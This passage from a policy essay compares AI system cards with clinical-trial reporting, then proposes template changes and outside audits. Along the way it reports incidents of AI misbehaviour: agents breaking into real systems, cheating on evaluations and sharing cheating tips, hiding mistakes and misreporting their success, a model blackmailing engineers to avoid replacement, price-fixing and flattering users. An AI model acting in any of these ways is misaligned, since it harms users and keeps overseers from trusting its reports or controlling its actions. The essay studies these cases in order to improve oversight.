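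None of the men was taking a drug, so none of the 238 symptoms they reported on the checklist was a side effect. Many of the symptoms were probably real, since men of that age have headaches and sleep badly whatever they take, but they are noise to anyone trying to learn what a drug does. Trials therefore ask the treated group and the placebo group the same questions and compare the answers. Even then, if the drug did nothing, a researcher who compared the groups on each of 53 symptoms would expect two or three to differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

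An open question produces less noise and lets patients report something that isn't on the list, but they forget things or don't think them worth mentioning. Since every man in the study took a placebo, the results can't show which method is better at catching a real and unexpected reaction.

*How experiences become data* describes trials of malaria and HIV drugs in which staff asked participants a general question, then went through a checklist with them, and later interviewed them in depth. The checklist brought out problems that the general question had missed, and the interviews brought out still more. The study concluded that no checklist could be long enough to prompt people to mention everything they would otherwise forget or consider irrelevant. None of the extra reports changed which problems the staff blamed on the drugs. But staff can misjudge individual cases, and a pattern may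 show up only when researchers pool many cases.

A small trial can miss some harms whatever method researchers use to look for them. The median trial in the WebCONSORT study had 98 participants. If half of them received the treatment, a side effect that occurs in 6% of treated patients would have about a one in 20 chance of not appearing in the trial (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). The researchers could then complete every checklist item on harms honestly and still miss that side effect.

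### Trial reports and system cards compared

CONSORT operates alongside several other institutions, and most of them have no equivalent for system cards.

| | Report of a randomised trial | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One main question, fixed before the first patient enrols | Dozens of questions, which the developer can change with each model |
| Record of the plan | Dated entry in a public registry | Thresholds in a safety framework, but no public list of planned tests |
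| Comparison | A control group that researchers treat and question in the same way | An earlier model, human scores or nothing |
| Who can refuse to publish it | A journal's editors | Nobody outside the company |
| Who can see the underlying data | Drug regulators, when a company seeks approval | In the EU, the AI Office |
| After publication | The text stays fixed apart from marked corrections | The developer can revise the card and the model |

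The lesson about enforcement applies most directly to system cards. A developer's announcement that it follows a template is like a journal's endorsement of CONSORT. It will probably improve reporting only modestly until someone with authority reads the cards and sends back those that fall short. The AI Office could do this for the reports it receives under the EU code. Neither California's law nor New York's provides for anyone to review a transparency report before the developer publishes it.

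Checking a system card would take substantial work, but a company that spends months training a model could afford it many times over. The specialist at *BMJ Open* spent about 11 minutes on each item. At that pace, checking one biology test against the 23 criteria in STREAM would take about four hours, and checking a card with ten such tests would take a working week.

COMPare's method does not yet work for AI system cards. Goldacre and colleagues could count 386 missing outcomes because the trial researchers had published their plans. AI developers don't publish their test plans, so readers cannot tell how many tests a company ran and left out of a card, and the lack of known cases is no reassurance. Registering tests in advance would let readers detect some of these omissions.

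Holding developers strictly to a plan would also be a poor fit for some of their work. A trial has one main question, but testers who probe a new model for strange behaviour do not know what they will find, and their best discoveries may come from following up something odd. CONSORT lets researchers report unplanned analyses as long as they label them. A system card could likewise mark which tests the developer planned before seeing any results and which it added or changed afterwards. A surprising failure would still be worth reporting, but readers would know to be more careful with a reassuring score from a test chosen late.

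The control group is harder to replace. A placebo group shows how many headaches patients would have had without the drug. A developer that finds some users became more isolated after months of using a chatbot usually can't say how many would have become more isolated without it. A template can require the developer to say what it compared the figure with, or that it had no comparison.

System cards would also need a template that changes much faster. Hopewell and colleagues took more than five years to produce the latest revision of CONSORT, from a first meeting in January 2020 to publication in April 2025, and surveyed more than 300 people. The basic design of a randomised trial hardly changed in that time. Five years ago, in December 2021, no developer had yet published a system card for a language model.

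## Risks that system cards missed or played down

System cards are new, but several serious risks have already been missing from them or easy to overlook in them. Sometimes the developer didn't know about the risk when it wrote the card. Sometimes it knew, but the card had no section for that kind of information. And sometimes it reported the risk many pages after a reassuring summary. A longer template might prompt developers to run more tests or share what they know, but it won't help readers who read only the summary.

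### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

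OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

| Check before launch | What OpenAI learned from it |
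|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide; none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |

OpenAI launched the update because the figures were good and the testers had only an impression. It later called this the wrong decision.

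OpenAI was partly aware of the risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance, but they had not made either subject part of the launch process. The original GPT-4o card, published in August 2024, eight months before the update, discussed the danger that users would come to rely on the model emotionally and promised further study, but OpenAI had no launch test for it when the update was released.

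The update also shows a limit of any template for system cards. OpenAI publishes cards for big launches, but it expected this change to be subtle and did not actively announce it, and it explained too little in its release notes about what was different. California's law now requires a report for each "substantially modified" model, but a developer could argue that a change of personality isn't substantial. Even if the change did count, the required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

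OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Its August 2025 GPT-5 card had a section on sycophancy, and an October addendum reported tests of emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder version of these tests, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and a grader checks every reply, not just the last.

### Break-ins that Anthropic had not noticed

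OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations between April and July 2026, during cybersecurity tests in badly configured environments. Anthropic did not notice at the time, although its system cards already had long sections on misaligned behaviour, where these incidents belonged. The company disclosed the break-ins on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar one.

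Anthropic found the first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, had a suitable heading for this incident, but Anthropic didn't yet know about it because nobody had read the transcript.

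A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report on risks across its models, notes that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the same report, gives the scale in its headline. If a template had required Anthropic to list a model's safeguards, the list would have been honest but possibly wrong. It would be better to require the date when someone last checked that the safeguards were switched on.

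OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. Its researchers have a model read conversations for signs that the user was dissatisfied, including signs the user may not be aware of giving, and then work out what went wrong. This can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after release, so the findings can't be in the card published at launch.

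### What developers knew and left out

No public case clearly shows that a developer knew of a risk and left it out of a card because no section required it, though three episodes from 2026 come close.

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and had used the wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

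OpenAI may have held back the wiki episode, but Fortune points out that the company did not say what it had known or when, so nobody outside can tell whether it knew before it published any particular card. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's defence that it considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already reported, including in its GPT-5.6 card. Readers of that card would have learned that agents sometimes used the internet in unintended ways, but could hardly have guessed that they had taken over someone else's website.

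The dates are clearer for the hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July while taking a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from OpenAI's technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Staff on duty decided in June that the test could continue.

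People at OpenAI knew something important before the GPT-5.6 card came out in July. Citing OpenAI's report, a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, says that a team's observation was never escalated. The people who write a card may therefore not know what others at the company know. The letter also describes the model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model. OpenAI had not released it, so there was no card to report its behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model either.

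In the third episode, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, running without the filters that block biological questions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the gap the same day, and nobody took the model itself or reached customer data. Anthropic described the misuse in its August risk report. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card came out between the tip and that report, and its contents page has no heading for security lapses. But the misuse involved an earlier model, so it is debatable whether it belonged in the new card.

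All three were events, while system cards mostly report properties, such as how often a model resists an attack in a test. OpenAI made the same distinction after the wiki episode, in a statement in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, which said the field needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Within two weeks it had published a framework for sharing incidents, along with six new ones. The framework was in effect a new template for information that had no suitable section in its system cards. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and made up data. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) also covers the disclosure.

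Outsiders can rarely prove a deliberate omission because they would need dated internal records showing who knew what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total to investigate how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Most readers of a system card will never get such access. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that developers don't leave things out.

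### Bad news below a reassuring summary

Readers can check whether a system card's summary plays down bad results, because both are in the same public document. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions (results worse than an earlier model's), but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

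Simula names three regressions. Anthropic's two-page executive summary treats them quite differently from one another:

| Subject | Executive summary | Later in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", largely dealt with by new instructions in the Claude app | Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of long conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview |
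| Prompt injection | Broadly comparable with recent models, and the best result yet on an outside test | In a web browser with existing safeguards, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Sabotage of AI safety research | No mention | Mythos 5 continued sabotage already under way in 14% of runs, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8 |

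Simula's criticism is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic admits the regression in the summary. The regression is also uncertain. Mythos 5 scored 16 points lower than Mythos Preview, but the margins of error are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview. If these are the usual 95% margins, the margin on the difference is about 19 points, which is larger than the drop. Mythos 5 is probably worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 74%, because that gap is 20 points with a margin of about 17.

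With the Claude app's instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of these conversations, a higher rate than Opus 4.8 in the same app. But companies that build their own products on the model don't get those instructions automatically. On page 80, Anthropic encourages them to add similar ones and reports that the app's instructions did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping.

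The summary is more misleading about prompt injection. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on three of Anthropic's four kinds of test, and the summary mentions only those three. They are the outside test, in which Mythos 5 set a record, and the coding and computer-use tests, in which it came between the two older models. The summary leaves out the browser test, in which attacks succeeded 13 times as often as they did against Opus 4.8 with equivalent safeguards. The section on prompt injection opens by calling Fable 5 the company's "most robust generally-available model", but Opus 4.8 was the safer choice for someone using a browser agent with the safeguards then in place. Anthropic had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test and planned to deploy them, but the card did not explain why they were needed until page 97.

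The figures on sabotage come from the UK's AI Security Institute. Simula's summary reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. That matches the 14% and 2% in the card, but the summary leaves out that the institute's testers had written the start of the model's work, with sabotage already in it, and then watched whether the model continued it. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, it didn't sabotage anything, and it was less likely than the older models to refuse part of the work.

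The institute was unsure what the result meant for ordinary use, since a model may never be in that position, but called the increase noteworthy. Anthropic mentions the weakness in the key findings of its alignment chapter, without the figures, and says it does not consider the weakness fully novel or actively dangerous. An honest line in the executive summary would have given both the sevenfold increase and the condition. Anthropic's summary gave neither, and Simula's gave only the increase.

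Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers them a pattern across the industry. The GPT-5.5 card supports this. Its table covers nine kinds of disallowed content, and scores fell in six of them. OpenAI writes below the table that the model performs "on par" with its predecessor and that the regressions are not statistically significant for most categories. On extremism, the share of acceptable answers dropped from 100% to 92.5%. OpenAI traced a similar drop on hate speech to harmless translation requests, but gives no such explanation for extremism. "Most categories" also implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI does not say which.

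The prompts in that table are deliberately difficult, so 7.5% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Later in the card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor when working as a coding agent. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was low severity. OpenAI mentions none of these results in the card's introduction, where it says that the model comes with the company's strongest safeguards to date.

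Neither company is known to have replied to Simula. The analysis criticises Anthropic but also credits it with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with others and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

OpenAI has since tried to remedy this by opening the preview card for GPT-5.6 with a numbered list of the five most important things to know, starting with the models' greater ability in cybersecurity. A template could easily require such a list, but the developer would still choose the five items, and a prominent warning doesn't always work. GPT-5.6 later deleted users' files and whole databases despite earlier warnings from OpenAI, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a database of incidents.

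### Findings that no template asked for

Developers also publish damaging findings that nobody required them to disclose. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. The model read fictional emails showing that engineers planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, according to SOFX. California's law came four months later and has no item on blackmail.

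The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has several such findings. Anthropic let an outside company, Andon Labs, report that Fable 5 had tried to fix prices with its competitors while running a simulated vending machine business. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then went ahead. Claude also tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, which Anthropic lists as an example of the model's shortcomings as a researcher.

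Anthropic also announced in the original card that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people building rival AI models, and that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". A reader quoted the passage in Hacker News' *System Card* on the day of release. Simula criticised the hidden safeguard. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to an older model instead, and recorded the change at the front of the card. Without the card, users might have taken much longer to discover the safeguard.

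A developer can also choose to give itself a worse rating. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent break-ins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also has the higher rating. The executive summary of the June card had said "low" by mistake for its first two weeks, until Anthropic corrected it to "very low".

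These examples are evidence that developers report more than a template lists, but weaker evidence that they report everything important. Most concern strange behaviour in tests, which makes for alarming headlines but also shows that the company looks hard for problems. A developer has less to gain from volunteering that a product harmed its customers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed in August and called the report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check.

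### How long a risk takes to reach a card

The episodes with usable dates suggest that a developer can add a subject to its cards within months once the public is paying attention.

| Risk | First public sign | First covered in a card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | August 2024, in the GPT-4o card | The same card; test results in October 2025 | None for the subject, 14 months for results |
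| Sycophancy in ChatGPT | April 2025, when users complained | August 2025, GPT-5 | Just over 3 months |
| Blackmail by Claude in tests | May 2025, in the Claude Opus 4 card | The same card | None |
| Hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development | June 2026, in the Fable 5 card | The same card | None |
| Claude breaking into real systems during tests | July 2026, in Anthropic's announcement | September 2026, Fable 5.1 | About 1 month |

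The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. Researchers had published work on sycophancy in language models by 2023, so that delay could be more than two years instead of three months. The first known break-in by a Claude model happened in January 2026, which would make that delay about eight months. The delay in the emotional reliance row also depends on what counts as covering a risk, because OpenAI named the danger more than a year before it published a figure.

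The table also makes developers look better than they should, because a delay can be measured only for risks that eventually appeared in a card. It omits risks that no developer has covered, as well as subjects that cards once included but later dropped, such as environmental impact. An average of the delays in the table would therefore be too short.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

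The warning signs in these episodes look clearer now than they did then. The testers' unease about the GPT-4o update was harder to act on before anyone knew the update was harmful, because testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers sense something wrong with all 5 and with 15 of the harmless ones. A company that always acted on their unease would hold back 20 updates to stop 5. That may well be worth doing, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such signals even when the figures look good.

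The known cases are also an unusual sample, because they all left evidence. Millions of people used ChatGPT and could see the flattery. The wiki kept its edit history, which the researchers used to rebuild deleted pages. Anthropic's break-ins left transcripts, though its first search missed one. A slow, private harm, such as a loss of confidence among people who ask a chatbot about every decision, might leave no comparable trace. Experiments on incomplete lists suggest that readers wouldn't notice if a card omitted it.

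These cases also can't show whether templates made anything worse. In April 2025 no law yet specified what OpenAI had to put in a card, so a legal template can't explain the lack of a sycophancy test. Industry custom might, because OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on the same malicious uses that most cards focus on. But OpenAI might have left out the test even if it had never seen another developer's card.

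Nobody has compared the risks missed by developers who follow a template with those missed by developers who don't. Medical researchers could run trials of checklists because journals receive thousands of papers, but AI developers publish far fewer system cards. If one card in ten misses a serious risk and a good template would halve that rate, a trial would need about 430 cards with the template and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Anthropic released seven models with cards in the six months to September 2026. If four developers each kept up that pace, the trial would take about 15 years, and someone would still have to find out which risks each card had missed.

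## Whether a better template is enough or outside checks are needed

A 15-year trial of system card templates is unlikely, so the choice of remedy has to rest on smaller pieces of evidence. Some researchers want to redesign the template to make gaps easier to see and add a place for risks it doesn't list. Others think the layout hardly matters while developers assess themselves, and want outsiders to examine the company that publishes the card.

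### Seven ways to change the template

One option is a fixed core followed by an open section. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form of this kind, drawing on 68 papers about evaluation reporting. The form has set fields for languages, capability scores, safety scores and third-party assessments, then a space called "Developer Footnotes" for other details of the evaluation. The set fields make results easier to compare, and the footnotes give developers a place to report anything unusual. But a developer that would rather not report it can leave the space empty or write a general warning. Only two of the 90 model cards that Mehraj and colleagues collected had anything like the old caveats section.

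Developers could also be required to state what they did not test. This would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. But the list of untested things is endless, so a company could fill a page with harmless examples. A tighter rule would require the company to list every test that its staff or outside evaluators had requested but it decided not to run.

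A list of changes since the previous card would show where a model has got worse and which subjects have disappeared from the card. Anthropic would have had to report the rise in successful attacks on its browser agent near the front of its June 2026 card, and OpenAI would have had to state that bias no longer had a heading. Developers can get around this by replacing their tests, because a new test has no earlier score for comparison. A rule requiring the list would therefore also have to cover dropped tests, and make developers run each old test one last time on the new model.

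A template could also require a reason for every blank. Dhar and colleagues used published reports to fill in their form for several models, partly to find out what was missing. In the card for OLMo 2, a small language model, "N.A." replaces the score for a second style of prompting, the metric for the safety score, and all four entries on third-party assessment. In the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, the entire safety section is "N.A." Readers can't tell whether a test didn't apply, nobody ran it, or somebody ran it and withheld the result.

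A menu with those three reasons would remove most of the ambiguity. The most valuable entry would be "run but withheld", because a developer with bad results can otherwise appear to have no results. A developer could still choose "does not apply" for anything awkward, and would risk little unless the law forbids false statements on the subject.

Registering tests in advance would let readers count those that go unreported, as COMPare did for clinical trials. This is practical for AI research: in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. But many AI tests take hours rather than the years a clinical trial takes, so a developer could run a test privately, see a good result, then register the test and run it again. Registration would still reveal when a company planned a test in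 good faith and dropped it after a disappointing result.

Readers would have learned from a record of internal disagreement that some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the sycophantic update. This is also the easiest of these changes to undermine, because if staff know the company will publish their objections, managers may discourage written ones and people may voice their doubts only in conversation. The company would then lose a warning it used to have. Publishing only the reasons and a count, such as "two of five reviewers opposed release", would protect staff better than publishing names.

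Finally, developers could write separate documents for separate readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. Both worked for decades on such questions in sustainability reporting, where companies must disclose anything "material", meaning anything whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

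Separate documents would spare an investor from reading 200 pages. They would also make it easier for a developer to stress a model's abilities to investors and its limits to regulators. The short versions should therefore all come from the same full text, which at least a regulator can see.

### The same finding on two forms

Suppose a developer lends its new model to 200 accountants for three months to see whether it saves them time, and it does. As a side check, the company tests how well the accountants spot planted errors without the model. They spot 71% at the start of the trial and 58% at the end. The trial has no comparison group, so the model may not have caused the drop, but two of the five people reviewing the launch want a longer trial.

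A closed template with headings for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has no section for this finding, so the developer can fill in every section truthfully and score 100% for completeness without mentioning the accountants.

On a redesigned form the result depends on who fills it in:

| Part of the card | Entry from a willing developer | Entry from a reluctant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open section | Accountants spotted fewer errors unaided after three months with the model (58%, down from 71%) | Users should continue to exercise their own judgement |
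| Not tested | No comparison group; no follow-up after the trial | No trial in languages other than English |
| Changes since the last card | First trial to last longer than a week | No significant changes |
| Reason for a blank under "effects on users' skills" | No blank; see the open section | Does not apply |
| Registered tests | Time saved, as planned; error-spotting was a side check | Time saved, as planned |
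| Internal disagreement | Two of five reviewers wanted a longer trial | None recorded |

The willing developer might have published nothing on the closed form simply because nobody had the job of writing about accountants. When a company didn't mention a risk last year, the reason was often just that the form had no heading for it. The redesign would help most with companies like this developer, and there may be many of them.

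The reluctant developer's entries are harder to deal with. Several are true, and "none recorded" is also true if the two reviewers spoke up only in a meeting. A reader has no reason to doubt the rest. Someone would have to see the trial data or talk to the reviewers to discover the drop from 71% to 58%.

### The case for examining the company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors access to confidential information so that they can check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

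Advocates of outside checks point to a conflict of interest. A developer wants to release its model quickly and also decides whether the model is safe enough to release, so its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the tests or approve the launch early. A better template would not remove that pressure. Outside testers have no launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

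Their argument from secrecy is harder for supporters of templates to answer. Some of what readers would need to judge a model, such as the details of a weapons test or of the defences around it, should stay confidential because criminals could use it. So even an honest developer with a perfect template can't publish enough for readers to judge the model. In finance, companies open their confidential records to an auditor, who publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

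Brundage and colleagues also think a card describes too small a part of the company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers, and it keeps changing the filters and tools around them. A report on the best-known model can be accurate and still give a false idea of the danger. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, since it centred on an internal model that had no card.

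Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test AI models and could gain work from an auditing requirement. Much of the evidence that audits would improve safety is also based on analogies with other industries, where the paper acknowledges that oversight has sometimes failed badly. Enron's auditors missed a huge fraud, and regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

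### How much an outsider can check today

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) tested whether 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers could be validated using only the information released alongside them. About 13 of the claims (21%) could.

The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. A good template could deal with much of the first two, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for this purpose. But a template can't solve the lack of access, because a reader can't run a private test however clearly it is described. The figure is also a proof of concept based on Chaudhury's own scoring system, and it doesn't mean that the other 79% of claims were false. A claim that readers could check may still be wrong, and they won't know until somebody checks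 it.

Governments may struggle to do this themselves. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably can't investigate misleading statements about training data, because they lack expertise in AI. It advises against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify unless lawmakers also create a way to do so. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check the developers' claims. They conclude that the state will need more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

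Even a complete description of a test can leave some errors undetected. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Stern warnings reduced cheating but didn't stop it.

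Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without an audit for cheating. Readers of the card therefore couldn't rule out cheating, though the missing audit doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute has the same worry about its own capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of them, and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models in the cybersecurity tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

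Checkers can also disagree widely with one another. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, an earlier study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. They looked at different runs and counted different things, which may explain much of the gap. Readers would therefore learn little from a card that said only "audited for cheating", because they would also need to know who did the audit and how.

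### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit should state how much confidence it can support. Their four levels differ in how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
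| 2 | Several months or more | Key systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

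They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

A level 1 auditor would probably miss the accountants, because auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. If the launch was among the decisions examined, a level 2 auditor who interviewed staff and read the launch records would have a fair chance of hearing about the two reviewers' objections. This is a much stronger check than a box headed "internal disagreement", because the auditor can ask follow-up questions and the reviewers can answer in confidence.

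### Tests that outsiders run on every model

Outsiders don't always need a company's permission to test its models. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

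*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and runs every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

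| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Readers can compare these figures with far more confidence than the three virology scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in 2025, because one organisation ran the same scenarios on all the models. The differences are large enough to matter to a buyer. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't reliably predict how a particular model behaves from the company that made it.

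An outside tester can also keep reporting on a subject after developers stop. Gray Swan tests for some things that developers' cards cover less than they used to. Its nine risk areas include bias and interaction between people and AI, and it publishes scores for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", tricks that steer users against their own interests.

The figures also have limits. Each is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. That average would badly mislead a customer whose work resembled the one scenario. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't easily check whether Gray Swan's scenarios are fair, and readers have the same difficulty with OpenAI's internal tests.

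A model may behave differently among other agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A test that runs agents one at a time would miss this.

Set tasks also cover only part of what goes wrong in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the complaints, and Gray Swan's definition is broader, since it includes crossing a boundary to get a task done. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, offers firmer evidence from 8,600 real coding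 sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, for example by claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one they couldn't convert.

Outsiders who test a finished product can't see models that a company uses only internally or results it chose not to publish. No benchmark could have found the accountants' problem either, which appeared in people over three months.

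### Replacing the headings with an argument

OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in 2026. Like the Nimrod's safety case, these are structured arguments, so a reader can ask whether each step is true and whether the conclusion follows. A system card may include good scores under every heading but no explanation of why those scores would mean the model is safe.

Suppose a developer claims that a beginner couldn't use its chatbot to make a biological weapon. Its case might depend on four statements:

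- The filters recognise nearly all dangerous requests.
- They are switched on for every user.
- Users can't easily get around them.
- The company would notice quickly if they failed.

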